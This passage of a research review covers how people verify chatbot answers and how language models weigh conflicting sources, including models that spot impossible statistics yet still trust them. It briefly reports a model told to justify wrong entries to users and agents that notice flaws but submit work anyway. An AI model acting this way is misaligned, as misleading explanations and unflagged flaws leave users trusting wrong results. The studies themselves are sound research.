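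The payments can be used to estimate how often the AI would have to be right for copying its answers to pay. In the paid half of experiment 4, people who saw the AI's answers got 14% of questions right and 79% wrong, so they lost about 39 cents over the six questions. People without it lost about 4 cents. If all the wrong answers were copied from the AI, and people would have copied a better AI just as often, they would have come out ahead of the group without AI as long as the AI was right more than about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough, since some of the wrong answers were surely people's own, but most chatbots in use would easily exceed that figure on ordinary factual questions.

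Marcoccia and colleagues also contrast their results with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, although averaging the two views would have been more accurate. The comparison is loose because people can move part of the way towards another numerical estimate, but not towards a different answer about which animal is on the bow of a pirate ship. Many participants also had no answer of their own to defend.

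The effect of payment is harder to explain by purely rational deference. If people had consulted the AI because they thought it knew better, they would have had at least as much reason to use it when paid, but they used it less. In experiment 3, they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions when paid and 5.3 when unpaid, and payment raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. In experiment 4, where everyone was shown the advice, payment doubled the share from 7% to 14%. The advice was the same in both groups, so some unpaid people must have accepted answers that they would have rejected with 10 cents at stake.

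Paid participants might have looked the answers up elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record, but it seems more likely that they gave more weight to what they already knew or suspected. People without the AI had the same reason to look things up, and payment didn't improve their accuracy in experiments 3 and 4. In experiment 2, payment helped both groups, so looking things up may have played a part.

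The unpaid behaviour is still reasonable, because if an error costs nothing, checking isn't worth the effort and people can finish a survey by copying the first available answer. The unpaid results are therefore a poor guide to what people do when a mistake would hurt them. The paid results are better evidence, although 10 cents is a small loss. With 10 cents at stake, people who had the AI declined 7% or 8% of the questions in experiments 3 and 4, while people without it declined about 40%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but payment raised declining by similar amounts with and without it.

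Shaw and Nave's experiments answer the objection differently. Their puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, so anyone can test an AI's answer without consulting a source. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which contradicts the question. People who accept a wrong answer to such a puzzle have skipped a check that takes a few seconds. Because Shaw and Nave also varied whether the AI was right, they could measure both what people gain from good advice and what they lose from bad advice.

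Neither design shows how people behave with an assistant that is right nine times out of ten, a question Marcoccia and colleagues leave open. People would probably decline no more often, but most of the answers they accepted would be right. The harm would depend on whether they could pick out the few wrong ones. People in the experiment that logged browsing managed this only partly, even though they had a search button beside the answer and their pay depended on being right.

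Knowing how often an assistant is right overall does little to help a reader decide whether to believe a particular answer. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. The film questions illustrate one difficulty. A friend who had seen *Bend It Like Beckham* might hesitate over the colour of the uniform, which would be a reason to look it up. Step 3.5 Flash answered that question fluently, even though it nearly always got it wrong.

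## Interfaces meant to make people check

Fluent wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong, so some designers add signals, such as confidence labels, to show which answers most need checking. Others make checking easier by putting the evidence beside the answer, or interrupt people with a delay or a button before they can accept it. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, a good signal improves the reader's estimate of *p*, and evidence beside the answer lowers *c*. An interruption adds time or effort, but designers hope it will make people think about an answer they would otherwise accept automatically.

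### Confidence labels and source icons

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied two common signals, a chatbot's stated confidence and icons showing its sources. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot. The team first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, using mock-ups of a chatbot that answered a question about a medicine's side effects with labels such as "high confidence" or "85%".

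All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure like 85% would mean. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. These differences matter because someone given advice about a medicine has good reason to check it if they read "85%" as a 15% chance of error, but not if they read it as "already verified".

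Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they sometimes verified answers, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said always. The survey's list of ways to verify included talking to a friend, so this doesn't conflict with the very low click-through rates in browsing records. Asking the chatbot how confident it was came near the bottom of the list, but 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and role-play.

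In the main experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day when it should be 100 mg. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five:

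- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a warning that few sources gave the same instructions

People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. The type of indicator explained less than 1% of the variation in any rating, and many ratings were no different from those of people who saw no indicator. But this comparison understates the effect of a confidence label, because it averages people who saw "high" with people who saw "low". Warren and colleagues also compared those two groups directly. The average accuracy rating was 3.77 among people who saw "high" and 3.62 among those who saw "low". Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so the label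 affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right.

Warren and colleagues put both high-confidence and low-confidence labels on right and wrong answers alike, so the labels couldn't have helped people tell which answers were right. The experiment shows that people respond slightly to a label, but it doesn't show how much an accurate label would help.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. The differences between indicators disappeared, and trust now depended mainly on whether the chatbot had been right. This is unsurprising, since people who know the answer no longer need a signal. Trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence signal (by 0.57 points) than a low-confidence one (by 0.41). Participants had nothing to click and no decision to make, so the experiment measured their perceptions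 but not whether they checked or how well they would have done with the answer.

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026), a German experiment, came closer to measuring checking by asking 1,417 people which answers to questions about the 2024 European elections they would choose to verify. The experiment varied several features of the answers at once. Neither a disclaimer urging people to verify nor a cited source made them more likely to choose verification. They were more likely to choose it when they doubted an answer's accuracy and less likely when the source was highly credible, like the Ipsos respondents who saw no need to click when they trusted a source. The experiment measured the intention to verify, which takes less effort than verifying.

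A stronger signal can make people rely on an answer too little. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. This trade-off is hard to avoid if the highlighted text is often correct. Highlighting could still be worthwhile where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

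### Links and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving people links and explanations helps them catch errors. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them answers from an invented AI system called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with links to three web pages, a paragraph of explanation written by GPT-4o (now several generations old), both, or neither. Participants could open the links but weren't supposed to search for themselves. The table shows how often they gave the right answer.

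| Added to Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases. People caught the most errors when they had links and no explanation. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, adding an explanation to the links would produce more right answers overall once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Most current assistants would exceed that on ordinary questions. People would still be worse at catching the assistant's errors than with links alone.

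The right-hand column is low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer. On such questions, the wrong answer often seems more plausible. Without links or an explanation, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%).

Kim and colleagues also recorded clicks. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference.

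Even after opening a link, people gave the wrong answer to 63% of the questions that Theta got wrong. Kim and colleagues had found the linked pages relevant and mostly accurate, so the evidence was usually there. Some people may have glanced at a page without finding the passage they needed. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, raising their average rating from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. An interface can therefore get high confidence ratings even when most of its users are wrong.

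Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which readers could notice without opening anything. One of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions, but most people still accepted the wrong answer even though these explanations were short. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

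Asking the chatbot again is another easy check. In a smaller study by the same group, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. The follow-up prompts took more effort, but people gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

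A link saves people from searching for a source, but they still have to find the relevant passage. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways to reduce that work. They gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the entries were wrong. Participants had to mark each entry correct or incorrect.

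One group had the full article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, chosen by a standard search method that compares words. The last group had an explanation written by GPT-OSS:20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
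| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's entries (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The passages saved more than a quarter of the time, and the explanations saved almost half. Neither had a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but people made very different kinds of mistakes with the explanations. Given that 30% of entries were wrong, the figures in the table imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the passages and 40% with the explanations. They accepted about 91%, 84% and 98% of the correct entries, respectively.

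Suppose people checked 100 entries from a system that was right 91% of the time, and caught errors and rejected correct entries at these same rates. With the full article, they would miss about two errors and reject eight correct entries. With the passages, they would also miss about two errors but reject 14 correct entries. With the explanations, they would miss five errors and reject two correct entries. The passages would suit someone compiling medical data, where a missed error could be dangerous and rechecking a rejected entry takes little effort. For a low-stakes table, the explanations could be better. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people would probably reject fewer entries once they learned that the system was usually right.

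Irons and colleagues also produced the explanations in a way that made them unusually misleading. They told participants that a second AI would check each entry and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that model to justify the entry even when it was wrong. Sometimes the model pointed out the error anyway. An AI checker instructed to look for errors might help people catch more of them, though people would still be relying on one AI to judge another.

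The harm from explanations appeared mainly in entries that summarised a finding or listed several items. For simple facts such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. On the more complex entries, people with the passages also seemed less accurate than those with the full article, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be because three paragraphs can easily leave out an item in a list.

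Irons and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and trust, but their study can't show how often people would choose to check, because they discarded results from articles where participants had hardly used the supporting material. They also replaced participants who had hardly used it on two or more of the three articles. Their findings therefore apply to people who have already decided to look. Among them, trust was highest in the group that missed the most errors, which is a good reason not to judge such a tool by how much its users trust it.

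### Making people stop first

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice with designs they called cognitive forcing functions, which disrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The advice came from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

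Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people check an AI's suggestions. In one, people had to click to see the suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. The study compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all.

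When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with one of the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% of the time with a forcing design. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm. The three designs didn't differ significantly.

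Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. People did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%, though a difference that small could be due to chance. With an AI that was right 91% of the time, a 5-point loss on right suggestions would outweigh a 19-point gain on wrong ones, leaving people with about three fewer right answers in every 100.

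At £12 an hour, a 30-second delay also costs 10p in waiting time. Even if the delay never led anyone to reject a right suggestion, it would take about 58 delays with such an AI to produce one extra right answer, at a total cost of nearly £6. The delay would therefore make sense only where errors are expensive or the AI is much less reliable.

People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. Those who gave their interface higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could pick one that leads people to miss more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefit depended partly on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, only those who enjoy it more than average clearly improved when the AI was wrong. Both groups got better at finding the ingredient, the easier part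 of the task.

Buçinca and colleagues measured accuracy and reliance, but their designs prompted people to use what they already knew rather than consult other evidence. That works for recognising rice on a plate, but a pause would help less if someone had no idea when the Bob Marley Museum opened.

### Buttons for checking

A verification button gives people outside evidence as well as a reason to pause. In the Penn State study *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try a supposed health assistant that always gave false information. It claimed, for example, that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. A more conversational tone made the false answers more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements, which people are less likely to apply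 to a conversational chatbot.

The assistant came in four versions. One had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, two had a button that let people check whether evidence supported the answer, and one had neither. In one of the button versions, people had to press it before continuing. In the other it was optional, and nearly half pressed it. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that the icon alone did not lower it.

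That is far more than the share of people who open links in everyday searches. But pressing a button takes less effort than reading a source, and these people believed they were testing a new product. Those who chose to press it may also have been more doubtful from the start. The compulsory button avoids this last problem because everyone in that group had to press it.

The main outcome was how credible people found the information. Every answer was false, so any loss of credibility counted as an improvement, and a button that made people suspicious of everything would have done just as well. To show that a button helps people tell true answers from false ones, an experiment would also need true answers and a measure of how often people wrongly reject them.

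### AI as a coach

Another approach is to use AI to teach people to spot false claims themselves. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* contrasts using AI "as a coach, versus as a crutch". The study behind it, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), followed 67 people for four weeks.

Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with Google search and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. Rani and colleagues had already removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so the study tested what people learn from a reliable assistant.

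Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people discussed an item with the chatbot. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of this decline came from fake items that people mistook for real. The decline is measured from the test at the end of the first session, after people had already used the chatbot, and not from "before the study started", as MIT News reports.

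The tests at the start of each session measure lasting skill better, and scores on them fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. People may have been tired or unwilling to make an effort just after the chatbot had done the work for them, then largely recovered before the next session. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so some of the decline may have come from boredom with the task rather than from the chatbot. The evidence that the conversations failed to teach people much is stronger. Rani, Danry and colleagues had already found in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025) that accuracy among 80 people rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot, then returned to 60% on new items without it.

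The advice to make AI a coach comes from an analysis of the conversations in the four-week study. Rani and colleagues used a language model to label the strategies in each conversation, such as asking guided questions or giving away the answer at the start. Guided questions were correlated with better detection of fake items afterwards (0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and weakly correlated with worse accuracy during the conversations. Danry concludes that people learn more from an AI that asks questions than from one that gives answers, but that it takes longer.

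This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because every participant used the same chatbot rather than some using a version that asked more questions. Guided questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before they spoke to the chatbot in each session. People may have learned from earlier sessions, or those who were already good at the task may have had conversations in which the chatbot asked more questions. Rani and colleagues also tested many strategies, and the correlation of 0.29 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), so it could easily be a chance result.

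## How models weigh conflicting sources

Search agents often find pages that disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites research that found contradictory evidence for a quarter of general-knowledge questions, even when the question was unambiguous. To decide how much weight each source deserves, an agent can test the source's claims or rely on cues such as who published them and how technical they sound.

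### A chat with an impossible number

Pradhan and Goley of Amazon had models read a workplace chat in which four sources give different values for a number, then asked the models for their own estimate. In one version, investors want to know what share of its customers a start-up keeps. A senior partner offers a gut feeling, a colleague passes on one figure from a bank and one from another company, and an analyst reports the result of his own statistical model. The other two versions are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

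The analyst's message takes six forms:

- a bare estimate, such as 75%
- the estimate with a suitable method (18 months of data on 2,400 accounts) but no statistics
- the same method with valid statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%
- the same method with impossible statistics
- an unsuitable method described in technical jargon, with statistics
- the same jargon without statistics

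A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. The analyst's impossible interval runs from 74.97% to 75.03%, a width of only 0.06 percentage points. With 2,400 accounts and an estimate of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 points, which gives an interval about 3.5 points wide. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times narrower than that, and a correct interval of that width would require data from about 8 million accounts.

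The marketing flaw is harder to see. The analyst compares seven regions that saw the advertisements with seven that didn't, using a test that ranks the real result against the results from every other way of dividing the 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 possible divisions, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. In the disease version, the flaw is a correlation of 0.97 between the model's estimates and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is implausible but not impossible.

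### The Source Preference Index

To measure how far a model follows the analyst, Pradhan and Goley use a Source Preference Index:

*(model's estimate − mean of the other sources) / (analyst's value − mean of the other sources)*

If the analyst reports 75% and the others report 45%, 48% and 45%, the others' average is 46%. A model that answers 65% then has an index of (65 − 46) / (75 − 46) = 19/29, or about 0.66. The index is 0 when the model's estimate matches the others' average and 1 when it matches the analyst's estimate. The chats have no right answer, so the index measures influence rather than accuracy.

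When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a suitable method and valid statistics to the bare estimate raised the index by 0.445 on average. Unsuitable jargon added very little, so the models didn't simply follow whoever sounded most technical.

Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018. Fact-checkers look for such conflicts, but some of the disclosures were hard to recognise. One epidemiologist's disclosure, "Same model that predicted the spring surge", sounds more like a recommendation.

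### Catching the flaw but not using it

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the experimenters counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. All six models caught the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five caught the disease flaw 75–97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 caught it only 20% of the time. No model caught the marketing flaw more than 23% of the time, and two never caught it.

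In the full chat, impossible statistics still made the analyst more persuasive. Compared with giving the method alone, they increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as valid statistics did, averaged over all models and versions. The results behind this average varied widely. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where an equal share would be 25%. It covers both chats in which some sources agreed with the analyst and chats in which none did.

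| Model | Start-up: no statistics | Start-up: valid | Start-up: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
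| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational agent would find impossible statistics no more credible than no statistics. In the start-up version, where the flaw is easiest to catch, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 meet that standard almost exactly. The standard is lenient, because an impossible figure suggests that the analyst was careless or dishonest. When asked which source was most credible in that version, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time without statistics and 52% of the time with impossible ones, so it took some account of the flaw.

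The disease version gives the clearest evidence that models can detect a flaw and still fail to take it into account. Five models usually caught the flaw when they saw it on its own, yet all five gave the analyst more weight with the implausible correlation of 0.97 than with the valid one of 0.71. The higher number looks more impressive to anyone who doesn't question it. The marketing version shows the same increase, but most models probably couldn't recognise the flaw there.

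Some of this is visible in the models' written reasoning, which was available for every model except GPT-5.4. In the start-up version, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval 29% of the time and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. Opus questioned it 15% of the time and endorsed the analyst in 65% of those cases. In one case, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the "most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it. In the other two versions, models questioned the statistics 6% of the time or less.

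A model that notices the flaw can still endorse the analyst without contradicting itself. If the analyst got only the margin of error wrong, 75% could still be the best estimate. But the model should explain why the mistake doesn't affect the rest of the analysis.

Other researchers have found the same gap in tasks where the flaw bears directly on the answer. In *CausalT5k* (2026), five models judged 1,000 arguments about cause and effect. They named the flaw, such as a hidden third factor, in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and then gave an answer that ignored it. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model whose weights anyone can download, found the most flaws but both found the flaw and gave a suitable answer in only 42% of cases.

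Agents doing longer work have similar trouble. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 100 research tasks and found that the agents' most common failure was noticing a flaw and submitting the work anyway. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents investigating the cause of a problem usually came across the deciding evidence but often failed to act on it. To find out why, the study replayed sessions, most of them from Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the Claude models that Pradhan and Goley tested.

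### What a checklist changed

If a model can catch a flaw but doesn't look for it, an instruction to look might help. Pradhan and Goley tested three such instructions. Telling models to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent made most of them trust the analyst less, whether or not the statistics were valid. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw that appeared in the experiment, including precision that didn't fit the sample size. A real user wouldn't know which flaws to list, so this tested the best that instructions could do.

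The table gives the index before and after models received the checklist, for chats in which the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| Model | Valid, before | Impossible, before | Valid, after | Impossible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
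| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The checklist helped all six models discriminate between valid and impossible statistics, though none did so perfectly. The gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics widened from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced "blanket skepticism" rather than discrimination, which is partly true of Opus and Sonnet, since they also gave much less weight to valid statistics. But GPT-5.4 gave valid statistics almost as much weight as before, and Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave them more.

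Opus and Sonnet probably lost trust in valid statistics because the checklist prompted them to look for faults. All six models had criticised every valid claim when asked for a review. The analyst was the only source who gave statistics that a model could check. The partner's gut feeling had no margin of error to criticise, so a model that marked down whatever looked questionable would move towards the sources that had explained least.

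### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal workings of Qwen and OLMo, which are open to researchers. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Researchers can find out what information these numbers contain by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one version of the chat and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning the wording of the first.

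Pradhan and Goley scored each probe by how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that distinguished suitable from unsuitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes that distinguished valid from impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. These probes scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models were given only the analyst's message. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models encode whether statistics are valid when given a claim alone, but that this signal disappears when they combine several sources.

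The scores for messages read alone need careful interpretation because Pradhan and Goley counted a probe that got every answer backwards as perfect. This happened when they trained probes on the disease version and tested them on the others. A reversed result shows that the model's numbers differ between the two kinds of message, but not that the model has a general sense of "impossible" that applies to any subject. The full chat still contained some of the information, but in a form specific to the start-up version's flaw. A probe trained and tested on that version of OLMo's chat scored 0.995.

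A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Pradhan and Goley also used causal tracing. They scrambled Qwen's internal representation of the analyst's message, which changed the estimate, then restored the original values one layer at a time to see where the original estimate came back. Restoring the message mattered most in the earlier layers, while in the later layers it mattered more to restore the position where the model was about to write its answer. The results were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, no form of the message had much effect on the estimate.

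Pradhan and Goley did this tracing with Qwen's written reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show what happens while a model reasons at length. But turning reasoning on or off made little difference to how Qwen and the three Claude models treated impossible statistics.

Pradhan and Goley then compared OLMo at four stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers, its index was 0.44 higher for suitable methods than for unsuitable ones. After the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, this gap was 0.61. Over the same stages, the gap between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. They suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training does little to teach models to check them. However, OLMo never caught the marketing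 flaw, even alone, which limited how much its average could improve.

### From relevance to authority

Earlier models seem to have paid less attention to signs of rigour. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They measured each passage's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. The models, now long outdated, included LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant.

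Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. Opening a passage with a statement that it was about the question substantially raised its win rate, while adding scientific references had little effect or lowered it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Pradhan and Goley's result, because readers learn little from a reference list about how anyone reached an answer, whereas Pradhan and Goley's analyst describes the data and the analysis. Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was on its own. The ratings were only weakly related to which passages won, an early sign that a model's judgement of a source alone doesn't predict how it will use that source.

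*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, handled conflicting facts about fictional people, places and events when the facts were attributed to different sources. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. When a social media user's table of facts appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When the table appeared once with two users' names above it, the models still favoured the government's. They were therefore swayed by a second copy, which adds no evidence, but not by a second supporter, who might add some. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but often not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success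 training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, which reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Some preferences for particular sources are sensible. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly small ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The models chose papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. But in some tests they favoured outlets with fewer followers, and telling them to disregard the source mostly didn't work.

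An authoritative source can also make models more likely to accept false claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in The Lancet Digital Health. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, models accepted almost 47% of false claims in realistic hospital discharge notes but only 9% of myths from Reddit. Authority may not fully explain the difference, since models may have seen well-known myths debunked during training. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models were less susceptible, with some exceptions.

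Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents searching the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. They first identified which websites each agent favoured when the items met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement and the agent chose only one of the two. The typical agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

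Some of that difference could reflect real advantages of the favoured sites that the list of requirements did not cover. To rule this out, Song and colleagues swapped the site names on pairs of equally good items. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured site's name, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 38.5 points more often. In these two models, the effects were smaller for hotels and papers, at 13 to 20 points.

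Training can create such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops, in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when the products were equally good. Using a shop's record to break a tie does the buyer no harm, but a model might also rely on the record when it could see that the other product is better, as the agents did in the search experiment.

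### Whether trusting a described method is a mistake

A described method is often good evidence. Pradhan and Goley accept that giving more weight to a source with a sound method is reasonable. In their marketing version, the analyst ran an experiment, while the other figures came from a manager's gut feeling, an advertising platform and an agency. Many experts would side with the analyst, so a high index isn't in itself an error. Doctors' notes also usually deserve more trust than anonymous posts.

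Trusting the source with a suitable method is a heuristic in Gigerenzer and Brighton's sense, and it could work well wherever most people report their methods honestly. It fails when someone copies the language of a careful study to promote a false figure. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that AI systems need explicit rules that are open to challenge about when information about a source may affect their judgement. One such rule could let a model trust a source more for its method only after checking that the reported numbers are consistent with that method.

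A model can calculate the width of a confidence interval in one line of arithmetic, so the usual justification for a heuristic, that checking takes too much effort, is weak here. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If the model finds fault with every valid claim, as these models did when asked for a review, checking more often could lead it to reject good evidence. Training it to check would therefore have to reward it for accepting sound statistics as well as for catching impossible ones.

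### Newer models and track records

All six models in Pradhan and Goley's study now have newer successors. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, including some of these successors, on 500 invented scenarios. In one part, two sources contradict each other. One was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two track records and measured how much the model's choices changed. In a separate test, they varied whether the reports traced back to separate pieces of evidence or to the same one. The table gives results for six of the models.

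| Model | Identified the better record | Change when records swapped | Change with separate roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
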